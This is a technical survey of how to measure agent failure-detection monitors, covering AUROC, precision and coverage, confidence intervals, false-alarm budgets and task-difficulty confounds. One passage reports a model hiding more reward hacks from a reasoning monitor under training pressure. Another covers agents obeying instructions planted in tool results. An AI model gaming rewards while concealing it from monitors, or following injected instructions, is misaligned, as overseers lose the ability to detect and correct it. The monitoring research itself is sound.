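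Halfway through one agent's BrowseComp runs, a second model predicted failure better than the agent's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.56. The second model read the runs and looked for patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. At the end of the runs, stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81. Some evidence of failure was therefore available halfway through, although an AUROC of 0.68 is modest.

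### The goal-drift probes

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports a much stronger early signal. Its linear probes read the activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it worked on ALFWorld household tasks, and predicted failure three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989. The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on separately collected runs, which is a better guide to how the probes would perform on new ones. Similar probes on Llama-3-8B reached 0.97 to 0.98.

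The task may explain part of the difference from the research agents. Failures in ALFWorld seem fairly easy to predict: Baidya and colleagues' prefix score reached 92.5% accuracy there, compared with 65% to 75% in their other four collections. (Accuracy also depends on how often runs fail, so this is only a rough comparison.)

The signal an alarm uses probably matters too. The probes did far better than a baseline built from the agent's behaviour, which suggests that the activations contain information the agent's actions do not yet reveal.

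But a probe can score well by detecting the situation the agent is in. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* tested three methods for spotting harmful text or actions before a model produces them, each on a different family of models. Every method failed a check of either generalisation or specificity to the harmful behaviour. A probe on an ALFWorld agent might similarly react to a hard task rather than to anything going wrong in the run, which is a reason to compare runs of the same task.

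"Three steps ahead" and "halfway through" are also different tests. BrowseComp runs average about 32 steps, so three steps before the end is about 90% of the way through, while the halfway point is about 16 steps before the end. But the confidence signals were below 0.70 even at the 90% point, so timing alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

Counting back from the end can also let run length affect the score, as with the checkpoints discussed earlier. If failing runs last longer, a probe could succeed partly by detecting the step number. The researchers removed everything in the activations that varied linearly with the step number, and the AUROC stayed at 0.939 or above. A simple step count is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though the activations could still encode the step number nonlinearly.

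The task and the signal therefore look like better explanations than the definition of "ahead", but the evidence cannot separate the two. Separating them would require testing both signals on the same runs at fixed turns. For a rare alarm, the test should also report coverage at a strict threshold, because a high AUROC does not guarantee high coverage there.

### Failures of different kinds

An alarm that detects repeated searches will miss an agent that quickly settles on a wrong answer. In the chemistry benchmark described earlier, some failed runs reached the step limit and others committed to a wrong answer early. A monitor that flagged long, unproductive runs could be very precise and still miss most of the runs that committed early.

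Education researchers have found similar differences among school dropouts. *Preventing Student Disengagement and Keeping Students on the Graduation Path* (Balfanz, Herzog and Mac Iver, 2007) describes a study in Montreal that sorted dropouts into four types. "Maladjusted" students misbehaved a lot, had little commitment to school and got poor grades. "Quiet" students behaved well and were committed to school, but got lower grades than students who graduated. These two types made up 77% to 85% of the dropouts. An alarm based on bad behaviour would find the first type and miss the second.

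*Goal-Drift Probes* provides evidence against this explanation. It compared the directions in the model's activations that signalled different kinds of failure, and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.79 between any two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The paper concludes that the model has a single "about-to-fail" signal. If so, one probe could catch several kinds of failure. But the result comes from small models in one simulated environment, and it may not extend to research agents, whose failures can range from endless searches to quick wrong answers.

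### Training against the signal

An alarm can also lose coverage when training discourages the sign it relies on. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Talk of reward hacks (shortcuts to a high score) fell by 61% during the run, but signs of them in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, talk of hacks stayed roughly constant.

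Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. At the start of that training run, it could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts, and by the end at most 64%. Its precision might not have changed, because a model that mentions taking a shortcut may still be taking one. In that case, an operator who tracked only precision would not notice that the monitor was missing more shortcuts.

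This explanation applies only where training has put pressure on the signal. It is unlikely to explain why the research agents' confidence was uninformative halfway through, since the same signal worked well at the end.

### Combining narrow alarms

If each alarm recognises a different kind of failure, several together can catch more than any one of them. Let c₁ and c₂ be the coverage of two alarms, and c₁₂ the share of failing runs that both flag. A rule that flags a run when either alarm goes off has a coverage of

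c = c₁ + c₂ − c₁₂.

Subtracting c₁₂ avoids counting the shared failures twice. The false-positive rate works the same way:

f = f₁ + f₂ − f₁₂.

With more alarms, the result depends on all the overlaps among them. If n alarms go off independently among failing runs, their combined coverage is

c = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − cₙ).

Suppose the running example had four alarms, each of which flagged 36 failing runs and 4 successful ones by turn 5. The combined result could vary widely:

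| Overlap between the four alarms | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 16 | 48% | 90% |
| Independent | 120 | 16 | 40% | 88% |
| Same failures, different false alarms | 36 | 16 | 12% | 69% |

With no overlap, coverage quadruples and precision stays at 90%. In the last row, the extra alarms add false alarms without catching any new failures. Real alarms may be closer to that case if a badly failing run sets off several monitors while each monitor's false alarms fall on different runs.

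If the total were kept at 4 false alarms, each of the four alarms could flag only one successful run in 700. That would require stricter thresholds, so each alarm would catch fewer failures. Adding a fifth or sixth alarm would lower the limit for each one further.

Combining signals also helps little if they all measure much the same thing. Li, Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on their five uncertainty measures together, but these did no better than stated confidence alone at any point in the run. Baidya and colleagues had more success combining their two scores, which respond to different evidence at different times.

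### The sixth-grade dropout flags

Balfanz and colleagues built a combined alarm from school records. They followed almost 13,000 students in Philadelphia from sixth grade, when most are about 11 or 12, until a year after they should have graduated. About 57%, including students who moved elsewhere, did not graduate from the city's schools in that time.

The researchers looked for warning flags for which at least about 75% of flagged students did not graduate, and which identified at least about 10% of all the students who did not graduate. They call the first measure predictive power and the second yield, which correspond to precision and coverage. The yield threshold rules out flags that are nearly always right but apply to very few students.

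| Flag in sixth grade | Students flagged | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended 80% of school days or fewer | 1,934 | 83% | 23% |
| Failed mathematics | 1,801 | 81% | 21% |
| Failed English | 1,409 | 82% | 17% |
| Suspended from school | 845 | 80% | 10% |
| Unsatisfactory behaviour mark | 4,893 | 71% | 50% |

The precision requirement determined the attendance threshold. Attendance below 90% already lowered a student's chance of graduating, but it had to fall below 80% before three quarters of the flagged students failed to graduate. The researchers kept the behaviour mark despite its lower precision because it flagged half of all non-graduates. They left suspension out of the final set because nearly all suspended students also had a bad behaviour mark.

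The four remaining flags together identified 60% of the students who did not graduate. The shares that each flag identified add up to 111%, so many of these students had more than one flag. If the flags had been independent among non-graduates, together they would have identified about 75% of them.

The behaviour mark accounts for much of the combined coverage. The published counts imply that the two course failures and poor attendance together had about 37% coverage and 79% precision. Adding the behaviour mark raised coverage to 60% and lowered precision to 71%. About 62% of the 2,577 students it added did not graduate, only slightly above the 57% base rate.

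A school could also require several flags before taking action. This table shows the results, calculated from the published counts:

| Flags required | Students flagged | Precision | Coverage | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 5,772 | 71% | 60% | 32% |
| At least 2 | 2,274 | 83% | 27% | 7.5% |
| At least 3 | 945 | 88% | 12% | 2.1% |
| All 4 | 326 | 92% | 4% | 0.5% |

Requiring three flags gives almost the same precision and coverage as the turn-5 alarm. But non-graduation was much more common in Philadelphia than failure is in the running example, so the three flags multiply the odds of non-graduation by only about 6, while the turn-5 alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 21.

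The flags missed 2,765 non-graduates. Of these, 21% had transferred or moved away, compared with 8% of the non-graduates who had all four flags. Some of the misses therefore come from counting these students as failures, since a student whose family moves to another city may show no sign of trouble in sixth grade.

Waiting for later evidence might not have helped as much as it does with agents. Balfanz and colleagues cite a study of another city in which fewer students developed their first warning signs in seventh, eighth or ninth grade than in sixth, and those later signs predicted dropping out less well.

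## How far a failure rate from few alarms can be trusted

The turn-5 alarm's 90% precision was measured on 40 flagged runs. Another 1,000 runs of the same agent, with the same monitor, could easily give 85% or 95%. A confidence interval puts limits on that variation, but the usual formulas make two assumptions that often fail: that the runs are independent, and that nobody picked the alarm because it looked good on those runs.

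### Confidence intervals for precision

The textbook formula, called the Wald interval, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the observed precision and n the number of flagged runs. It works badly for a rare, reliable alarm. With 18 failures in 20 flagged runs, it stretches from 77% to an impossible 103%. With 20 in 20, it shrinks to a single point at 100%, as if no future alarm could be false. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas for small tests of language models for this reason. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated how often the intervals contain the true value. For high rates and fewer than 50 cases, Wald intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time often did so less than 90% of the time, and occasionally only about 60%.

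The Clopper-Pearson interval excludes any true failure rate that would make the observed count too unlikely. If the true rate were 76%, a monitor with 40 alarms would see 36 or more failures only 2.5% of the time, so 76% is the lower limit. The upper limit is 97%, the rate at which 36 or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. For x failures in n flagged runs, the limits are quantiles of the beta distribution:

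lower = Beta⁻¹(0.025; x, n − x + 1), upper = Beta⁻¹(0.975; x + 1, n − x).

This interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, so it tends to be slightly wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is a little narrower and needs only a calculator:

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4), with z = 1.96.

Its centre is close to the failure rate you would get by adding two failures and two successes to the data, which pulls extreme results towards 50%.

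| Flagged runs | Failed | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 68% to 99% |
| 40 | 36 | 81% to 99% | 77% to 96% | 76% to 97% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% | 87% to 93% | 87% to 93% |

The width of the confidence interval depends on the number of flagged runs, not the total number of runs. Anglin calculates that measuring a precision of 90% to within 5 points takes about 145 flagged cases, and to within 2.5 points about 560. Because the turn-5 alarm flags 4% of runs, this would require recording about 3,600 and 14,000 runs respectively.

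Even the lower limit of 76% is far above the 30% base failure rate, so 40 alarms are enough to show that this alarm is informative, though too few to predict its precision elsewhere. That prediction depends on the likelihood ratio, and the estimate of 21 depends on only 4 false alarms, with an approximate 95% interval of 7.5 to 58. On the easier tasks from the first section, where 3% of runs fail, precision could therefore be from about 19% to 64%.

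### When there are no false alarms

A monitor that flags none of n successful runs can still have a substantial false-positive rate. The largest rate f that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

A monitor with a false-positive rate f of 12% would raise no false alarms in 23 successful runs about one time in 20. The approximation f ≈ 3/n, where n is the number of successful runs, gives 13%.

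Suppose a monitor flags 12% of failing runs and none of 23 successful ones. Its observed precision is 100%, but if its true false-positive rate were 12%, it would flag failures and successes equally often and be useless.

Ruling out a false-positive rate above 5% takes 59 successful runs with no false alarms, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299. Ruling out a rate above 0.04%, the level needed for 90% precision on the easier tasks, would take more than 7,000.

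### Repeated attempts at the same task

Benchmarks often run an agent several times on each task, and these attempts are not independent cases. If a task is impossible for the agent, every attempt fails, and the fourth failure adds little information to the first three. (Whether an alarm detects anything beyond hard tasks is a separate question for the next section.)

The design effect measures how much information this overlap removes:

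design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1),

where B is the number of flagged runs per task and ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between tasks. Suppose the 40 flagged runs came from 10 tasks with 4 runs each, and ρ were 0.5. The design effect would be 2.5, so the 40 runs would carry as much information as 16 independent ones. The Wilson interval would widen from 77–96% to 67–98%. Anglin's simulations favour a further correction when there are few groups. With 10 tasks, it lowers the effective number to 12 and the bottom of the interval to 63%.

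Resampling by task avoids the need to estimate ρ. The analyst draws tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps every run of each task drawn, and calculates precision. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) does this for pass rates on 15 tasks with five attempts each. Intervals that treated every attempt as independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower, so they overstated how certain the pass rates were.

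When every alarm is correct, resampling can't show the uncertainty in precision, because every resample also has a precision of 100%. To address this, Anglin adds an invented group with one success and one failure before resampling. For an alarm, that would be an extra task with one correct alarm and one false one. Resampling whole groups also gave intervals that were too narrow with fewer than 20 groups of about 30 cases each.

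Runs may need to be grouped by something larger than a task, such as a codebase. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that coding tasks from the same codebase may share features that affect every model's results, and that resampling whole codebases can change which model ranks first. One of its benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, has only 12 codebases, so the paper treats this resampling as a stress test rather than an accurate measure of uncertainty. Grouping matters less if the operator will only use the monitor on the tasks it was tested on.

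### Choosing the alarm on the test data

An analyst who tries many combinations of indicator, threshold and turn, then reports the precision of the best one, will probably overstate it. Suppose 20 candidate alarms each flag a separate set of 40 runs, and each has a true precision of 70%. On average, the best of them will appear to have a precision of 83%. In about one search in 20, the best will reach 90% or more. At 90%, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which does not account for the other 19 candidates, is 76% to 97% and excludes the true value.

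This optimism shrinks as the number of alarms grows. Balfanz and colleagues also looked for school-dropout flags that met a precision target, but each of their flags applied to at least 845 students, so chance could raise the measured precision by only a percentage point or two.

The remedy is to choose an alarm on one set of data and measure its precision on another, as De Negri and colleagues did with their thresholds. A monitor that learns its score from data needs a third set for training. Runs of the same task should all go into the same set, or the monitor may score a test run using what it learned about that task in training.

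When alarms are rare, the split widens the interval considerably. Dividing the running example's 1,000 runs in half would leave about 20 flagged runs for the test, and 18 failures among them would give an interval of 68% to 99%. The split is still worthwhile, because without it the estimated failure rate would be inflated.

### False alarms accumulate over a run

A monitor that checks every turn has many chances to disturb a good run. If it has a false-alarm probability of p on each of n independent turns, the chance of at least one false alarm is

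1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each turn has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a successful run of 20 turns has an 18% chance of at least one. In the running example, about 127 of the 700 successful runs would be falsely flagged, compared with 4 for the turn-5 alarm. Keeping the total to 1% over 20 turns would require a rate of about 0.05% per turn.

Turns are rarely independent, so the per-turn false-alarm rate p doesn't determine the share of runs with at least one false alarm over n turns. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the limits. The share can be as low as p if the same few runs trigger all the false alarms, and as high as np if each alarm falls on a different run. At 1% per turn over 20 turns, it is between 1% and 20%.

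The budget should therefore apply to whole runs. A run raises an alarm if its highest score crosses the threshold, so the analyst records the highest score of each successful calibration run and sets the threshold high enough that few of these scores exceed it. This accounts for correlation between turns.

How many calibration runs may exceed the threshold depends on the guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare two kinds. The weaker one keeps the false-positive rate within budget on average over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn. It requires

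(false alarms in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget,

where n is the number of successful calibration runs. With 100 of them and a 5% budget, 4 false alarms are acceptable. The stronger guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. Under Gao's version of it, 100 successful runs allow only 1 false alarm.

The difference matters most in small samples. With 23 successful runs, the weaker guarantee allows a threshold at the highest score among them, because 1/24 is below 5%. The false-positive rate would then be about 4% on average, but it could be as high as 12% for a particular set of 23, as calculated above. An operator who calibrates once and then relies on the threshold for months needs the stronger guarantee.

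### Sequential tests

A threshold on the highest score ignores the rest of the run. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use the whole history of scores instead. After each step they estimate

Mₜ = (probability of the scores so far in a failing run) / (probability of the same scores in a successful run).

M is a likelihood ratio for everything the monitor has seen. If the two probabilities were known exactly, Ville's inequality would guarantee that M reaches 1/α in at most a fraction α of successful runs, however long they last. Allowing false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs would give a threshold of 20. In the running example, a ratio of 20 would raise the odds of failure from 3:7 to 60:7, so about 90% or more of the alarms would be correct.

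In practice, the monitor has to estimate the ratio, and errors in that estimate can break the guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore use one part of their calibration data to estimate the ratio and another to set the threshold from each successful run's highest value of M. If there are too few successful runs, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

The method was tested on mathematics and question-answering tasks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, it caught 78% of failures and flagged 31% of successes with a 40% budget. A single threshold on the original scores, calibrated the same way, caught 36% of failures and flagged 12% of successes.

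Schirmer and colleagues found the simple threshold more competitive. They monitored mathematics solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and a small Mistral model, which solved 26%. The simple thresholds and the sequential tests generally stayed within budget. However, the sequential test that used an estimated ratio with the theoretical threshold of 1/α exceeded the 5% and 10% budgets on Mistral, as the estimation problem would suggest. The sequential test with a calibrated threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the simple threshold with the stronger guarantee, but the simple thresholds flagged them earlier, about halfway through on average.

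The studies may disagree because they used different models to score the solutions. Their timing measures also differ. Schirmer and colleagues average only over detected failures, so a method that also catches some difficult failures late will look slower. Neither study shows which method is better for a rare alarm, since a 40% budget is far looser than the turn-5 alarm's false-positive rate of 0.6%. The quality of the scores mattered a great deal in both studies. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the external scoring model with Mistral's own word probabilities, detection at a budget of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

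### A separate threshold for each round

In Ruan and colleagues' method, the thresholds for the first six rounds act as gates, each stopping a run if a linear probe's score is too high. As with repeated alarms, each added gate can stop more runs that would have succeeded. If two gates each let through 98% of successful runs, together they let through between 96% and 98%, depending on how many of the same runs they stop.

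The researchers set each gate's threshold with a Clopper-Pearson bound. If a gate should pass 95% of successful runs, they choose the lowest threshold for which the bound, calculated on calibration runs, is at least 95%. They then try 46,656 combinations of targets for the six gates on separate validation runs and keep the one that saves the most tokens while letting enough successful runs pass all six.

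The tests used 800 runs for each combination of three small models and two simulated environments, TextCraft (crafting items in a text game) and WebShop (online shopping). The table shows the share of tokens saved when the target is to let 90% or 95% of successful runs finish.

| | 90%: six gates | 90%: best single gate | 95%: six gates | 95%: best single gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% | 25.8% |
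| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% | 10.7% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% | 14.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% | 8.0% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% | 3.8% |

Six gates outperformed one in every case, most clearly where the signal appeared late. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the probe's AUROC was only 0.59 in the first round but 0.90 in the third. A single gate can stop runs in only one round, while six gates can let runs continue through the early rounds and stop them later. The token savings overstate the waste avoided because they include tokens from successful runs that the gates wrongly stopped. The savings also shrink quickly as the budget tightens, ranging from 7% to 32% with a target of 97%.

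Searching so many combinations could easily select one that does better on the validation runs than on new ones, so the researchers require 2 percentage points more than the target in validation. They tested this on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B by repeating the whole procedure on 20 random splits of the tasks. The margin reduced the number of splits that missed the target from between 6 and 12 to between 1 and 4, depending on how strict the target was. The average stayed close to the target even without the margin, so most misses came from ordinary variation between splits. But in one split with a 97% target, the search chose gates that stopped no successful runs in validation and 4.3% of them in the test.

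For a formal guarantee, Ruan and colleagues freeze the chosen gates and calculate one more Clopper-Pearson bound on new runs, which makes the size of the earlier search irrelevant. Guaranteeing that 98% of successful runs will survive takes at least 149 successful runs, and guaranteeing 99% takes at least 299. The formula behind this guarantee, which they call exact, assumes independent runs. Their TextCraft data has eight runs per task, so a guarantee based on similar data would be less certain than it appears.

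The method saves very few tokens when successes are scarce. On ALFWorld's household tasks, where Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs, the gates saved between 2% and 4% of tokens.

### High AUROCs at a fixed budget

Gao tested monitors that read a model's activations in four settings and set every threshold in advance, using the stronger guarantee. The table shows monitors that combine activations with visible information, such as the text of the request. "Negative cases" are cases without the event the monitor should detect.

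| | Event | Negative calibration cases | AUROC | 5% budget: detected | 5% budget: false positives | 10% budget: detected | 10% budget: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | High-stakes request | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR | Model refuses | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Agent obeys a planted instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |
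| ST-WebAgentBench | Agent fails its task | 23 | 0.871 | no alarms | no alarms | no alarms | no alarms |

Gao had required 80% detection at both budgets, and no monitor reached it. Despite an AUROC of 0.957, one monitor missed more than a third of the high-stakes requests at the 5% budget.

For a rare alarm, though, the first two results are good, with likelihood ratios of about 97 and 30 at the 5% budget, compared with 21 for the turn-5 alarm. But the published rates imply that the 97 is based on only 2 false alarms. The small calibration sample made the first threshold stricter than necessary. With 69 negative cases, the 5% budget allows no false alarms in calibration, and the resulting threshold flagged only 0.7% of negative cases in the test. More calibration data might have allowed a lower threshold and more detections.

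AgentDojo tests whether an agent follows a malicious instruction hidden in the result of a tool call. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a case as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered an alarm. A second monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. But at the 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, so its true detection rate is probably below 8%.

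The detection rate also depends on the number of attempts. When Gao used only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated, the combined monitor detected 14% of unsafe cases at the 5% budget, compared with 3% for ten attempts. That comparison included only 14 unsafe cases, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a threshold for systems that retry ten times clearly needs its own calibration.

On ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor had only 23 negative calibration cases, but the 5% budget requires 59 and the 10% budget requires 29. Gao's rule therefore sets the threshold to infinity, and the monitor abstains. Reporting a false-positive rate of 0% would be misleading, because the monitor could not raise any alarms.

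### When a calibrated budget drifts

A calibrated threshold is reliable only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. On AgentDojo, Gao's threshold for the 10% budget should have kept the false-positive rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. But the monitor that used activations alone flagged 14 of 75 negative test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false positives would have been about 0.2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two sets came from the same benchmark but had different user tasks.

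Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, measured drift over time in a financial forecasting problem. The task was to predict when a statistical test would start classifying a share price as explosive, meaning its growth was accelerating too fast for a random walk. The data covered 350 US shares from 2004 to 2011. Singh used one period to set thresholds for budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 false alerts per share per year, then applied them unchanged to a later period. The table shows how many false alerts the models produced.

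| | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days ahead, all training data | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.84 |
| 10 days ahead, small balanced sample | 0.61 | 1.03 | 1.64 |
| 20 days ahead, all training data | 1.20 | 1.57 | 2.48 |
| 20 days ahead, small balanced sample | 0.91 | 1.34 | 2.01 |

Under the strictest budget, the number of false alerts was furthest from the plan in relative terms. Models trained on all the training data produced more than twice as many as planned. Singh attributes the gap to differences between the score distributions of the two periods. A strict threshold is especially vulnerable to such a change because it depends on the few highest scores.

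Comparing alarms by their planned budgets can therefore mislead. At the 0.5 budget for 10 days ahead, the model with all the data detected 15.3% of the episodes and the model with the balanced sample detected 11.5%. But the model with all the data produced 1.16 false alerts per share per year, nearly twice as many as the balanced model. At the next budget, the balanced model produced 1.03 and detected 24.1% of the episodes, so it was the better model at a similar number of actual false alerts.

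An operator can catch this kind of drift by checking alarms on recent runs, but not from the original calibration data, however large the sample.

### Checking only the flagged runs

Reviewing runs takes time, so an operator may check only those with an alarm. In the running example, reviewers would read 40 transcripts, find 36 failures and correctly estimate precision at 90%. They would learn nothing about coverage, because the other 264 failures are among the 960 runs that nobody checked. (If alarms also lead to interventions, the outcomes of flagged runs change too, which a later section covers.)

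Reviewers can fix this by also checking a random sample of unflagged runs. Suppose they read 96 of the 960, or one in ten, and find 26 failures. Multiplying by 10 gives an estimate of 260 missed failures, so coverage is 36 / (36 + 260), or 12%. Allowing for sampling error, the plausible range is about 9% to 16%.

Without the weights, coverage would appear to be 58%, very different from the weighted estimate, because 36 of the 62 failures the reviewers found had alarms. Medical researchers call this error verification bias, or partial verification bias. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) studied it in simulations of algorithms that search patient records. Ignoring the different checking rates produced substantial errors, but precision was unaffected because reviewers checked every flagged patient. Weighting a random sample of the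 unflagged patients removed nearly all of the bias.

The sample has to be random. If reviewers mostly read unflagged runs that led to a complaint, they will overestimate the failures the monitor missed and underestimate its coverage. Reviewers also shouldn't know which runs the monitor flagged. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) hid the automated judge's verdict from the human annotator, then weighted the results to represent the full set of transcripts. It checked only ten transcripts per judge, enough to notice a badly miscalibrated judge but not to measure its error rate precisely.

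When failures are rare, even a well-designed sample may contain very few that the alarm missed. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) set a target of 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, with 100 confirmed problems in total. Finding that many problems was difficult, and the paper's estimates of coverage had wide intervals. If reviewers found no failures in 25 of the running example's 960 unflagged runs, up to 11% of the 960 could still be failures, or about 108 runs. Coverage could then be as low as 25%.

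## Whether the alarm reads the run or only the difficulty of the task

Suppose the 1,000 runs in the running example are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the monitor flags every attempt at four tasks that the agent fails nine times out of ten. It flags 40 runs, and 36 of them fail, the same figures as for the turn-5 alarm. But this monitor uses nothing from the runs themselves, so it could have raised all 40 alarms before the first turn.

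The alarms are still correct, but they are less useful to an operator because a fresh attempt at one of these four tasks also has a 90% chance of failing. If the alarms had instead flagged bad attempts at tasks the agent usually solves, restarting would probably work.

### Two Django tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two coding tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other only once. A predictor that never sees a run could give every attempt at the easier task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder one 0.9.

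Of the 20 runs, 10 failed and 10 succeeded, which makes 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run. Tied pairs get half credit.

| Failing run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Easier task | 81 | 81 |
| Easier task | Harder task | 1 | 0 |
| Either task | The same task | 18 | 9 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The AUROC is therefore 0.900. Within either task it is exactly 0.500, because all ten attempts at a task have the same score. An alarm with a threshold of 0.8 would flag the ten attempts at the harder task, and nine of those flags would be correct.

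### Same-task and cross-task pairs

Any AUROC calculated over several tasks splits in the same way:

A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross.

A_within is the AUROC over pairs from the same task, A_cross is the AUROC over all other pairs, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. If task u has Pᵤ failing and Nᵤ successful runs, then

w = Σ PᵤNᵤ / (Σ Pᵤ × Σ Nᵤ).

In the Django example w is 18%, but it shrinks as tasks are added. With M tasks that all have the same mix of outcomes, w is 1/M. If a benchmark has only one run per task, w is zero. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) points out that even a high pooled AUROC from such a benchmark can't be evidence of information about the attempt beyond its problem.

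*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) notes that a model can rank cases well inside every group and still have a poor overall AUROC if its scores aren't comparable between groups. A good monitor could have this problem if its scores run high on long tasks and low on short ones.

### The repeated-attempt study

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both parts on collections in which the same model attempts the same task several times. They compare only runs by the same model, so "same task" below means the same task and the same model.

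| | SWE-agent | SWE-rebench | LiveClawBench | Latent Programming Horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Coding | Coding | Assistant tasks in ten domains | Coding |
| Runs | 80,036 | 67,074 | 6,834 | 5,000 per model |
| Tasks | 3,591 | 6,306 | 134 | 500 |
| Models | 3 from the Llama-3 family | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 17 | Laguna-XS.2, Qwen3.6-35B |
| Tasks with both outcomes | 22% | 28% | 22% | 41% and 35% |
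| Same-task pairs (w) | 0.025% | 0.003% | 0.009% | 0.07% (Laguna) |

In every collection where the share was calculated, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC consist of runs from different tasks or different models. If a monitor for Laguna-XS.2 improved from guessing to perfect ranking within tasks while its cross-task rankings stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

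The researchers trained predictors on the first few turns of each run and split the data so that no task appeared in both the training and test sets. They compared these predictors with a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run only by how often the same model fails that task.

| | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, turn 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| SWE-agent, turn 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
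| SWE-agent, turn 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| SWE-agent, turn 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| SWE-agent, difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| SWE-rebench, turns 2 to 20 | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| SWE-rebench, difficulty oracle | 0.974 | 0.500 |

On SWE-agent, the run itself becomes more informative as it progresses. This also held in a fixed group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, where the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 at turn 1 to 0.598 at turn 10. On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stayed at chance throughout, although the pooled figures look fairly good.

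The oracle needs a record of earlier attempts, but cruder information can also predict outcomes well. On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's labels for difficulty and subject gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826 before the agent had done anything. The model's name alone gave 0.568, so most of the difference in outcomes was between tasks.

Poor predictors don't seem to explain the weak early signal. The researchers rebuilt Automata, a published monitor, and matched its pooled AUROC on complete runs (0.806 versus 0.799 originally), but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. EarlyEval, a released system, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the first action, but its within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step and still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

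Linear probes on the models' hidden states did no better. Over the first ten turns of the Latent Programming Horizons runs, they averaged within-task AUROCs of 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B. Yet the hidden states almost perfectly identified the codebase the agent was working on. The gates of Ruan and colleagues and the goal-drift probes use similar signals, so part of their success may also come from differences in task difficulty.

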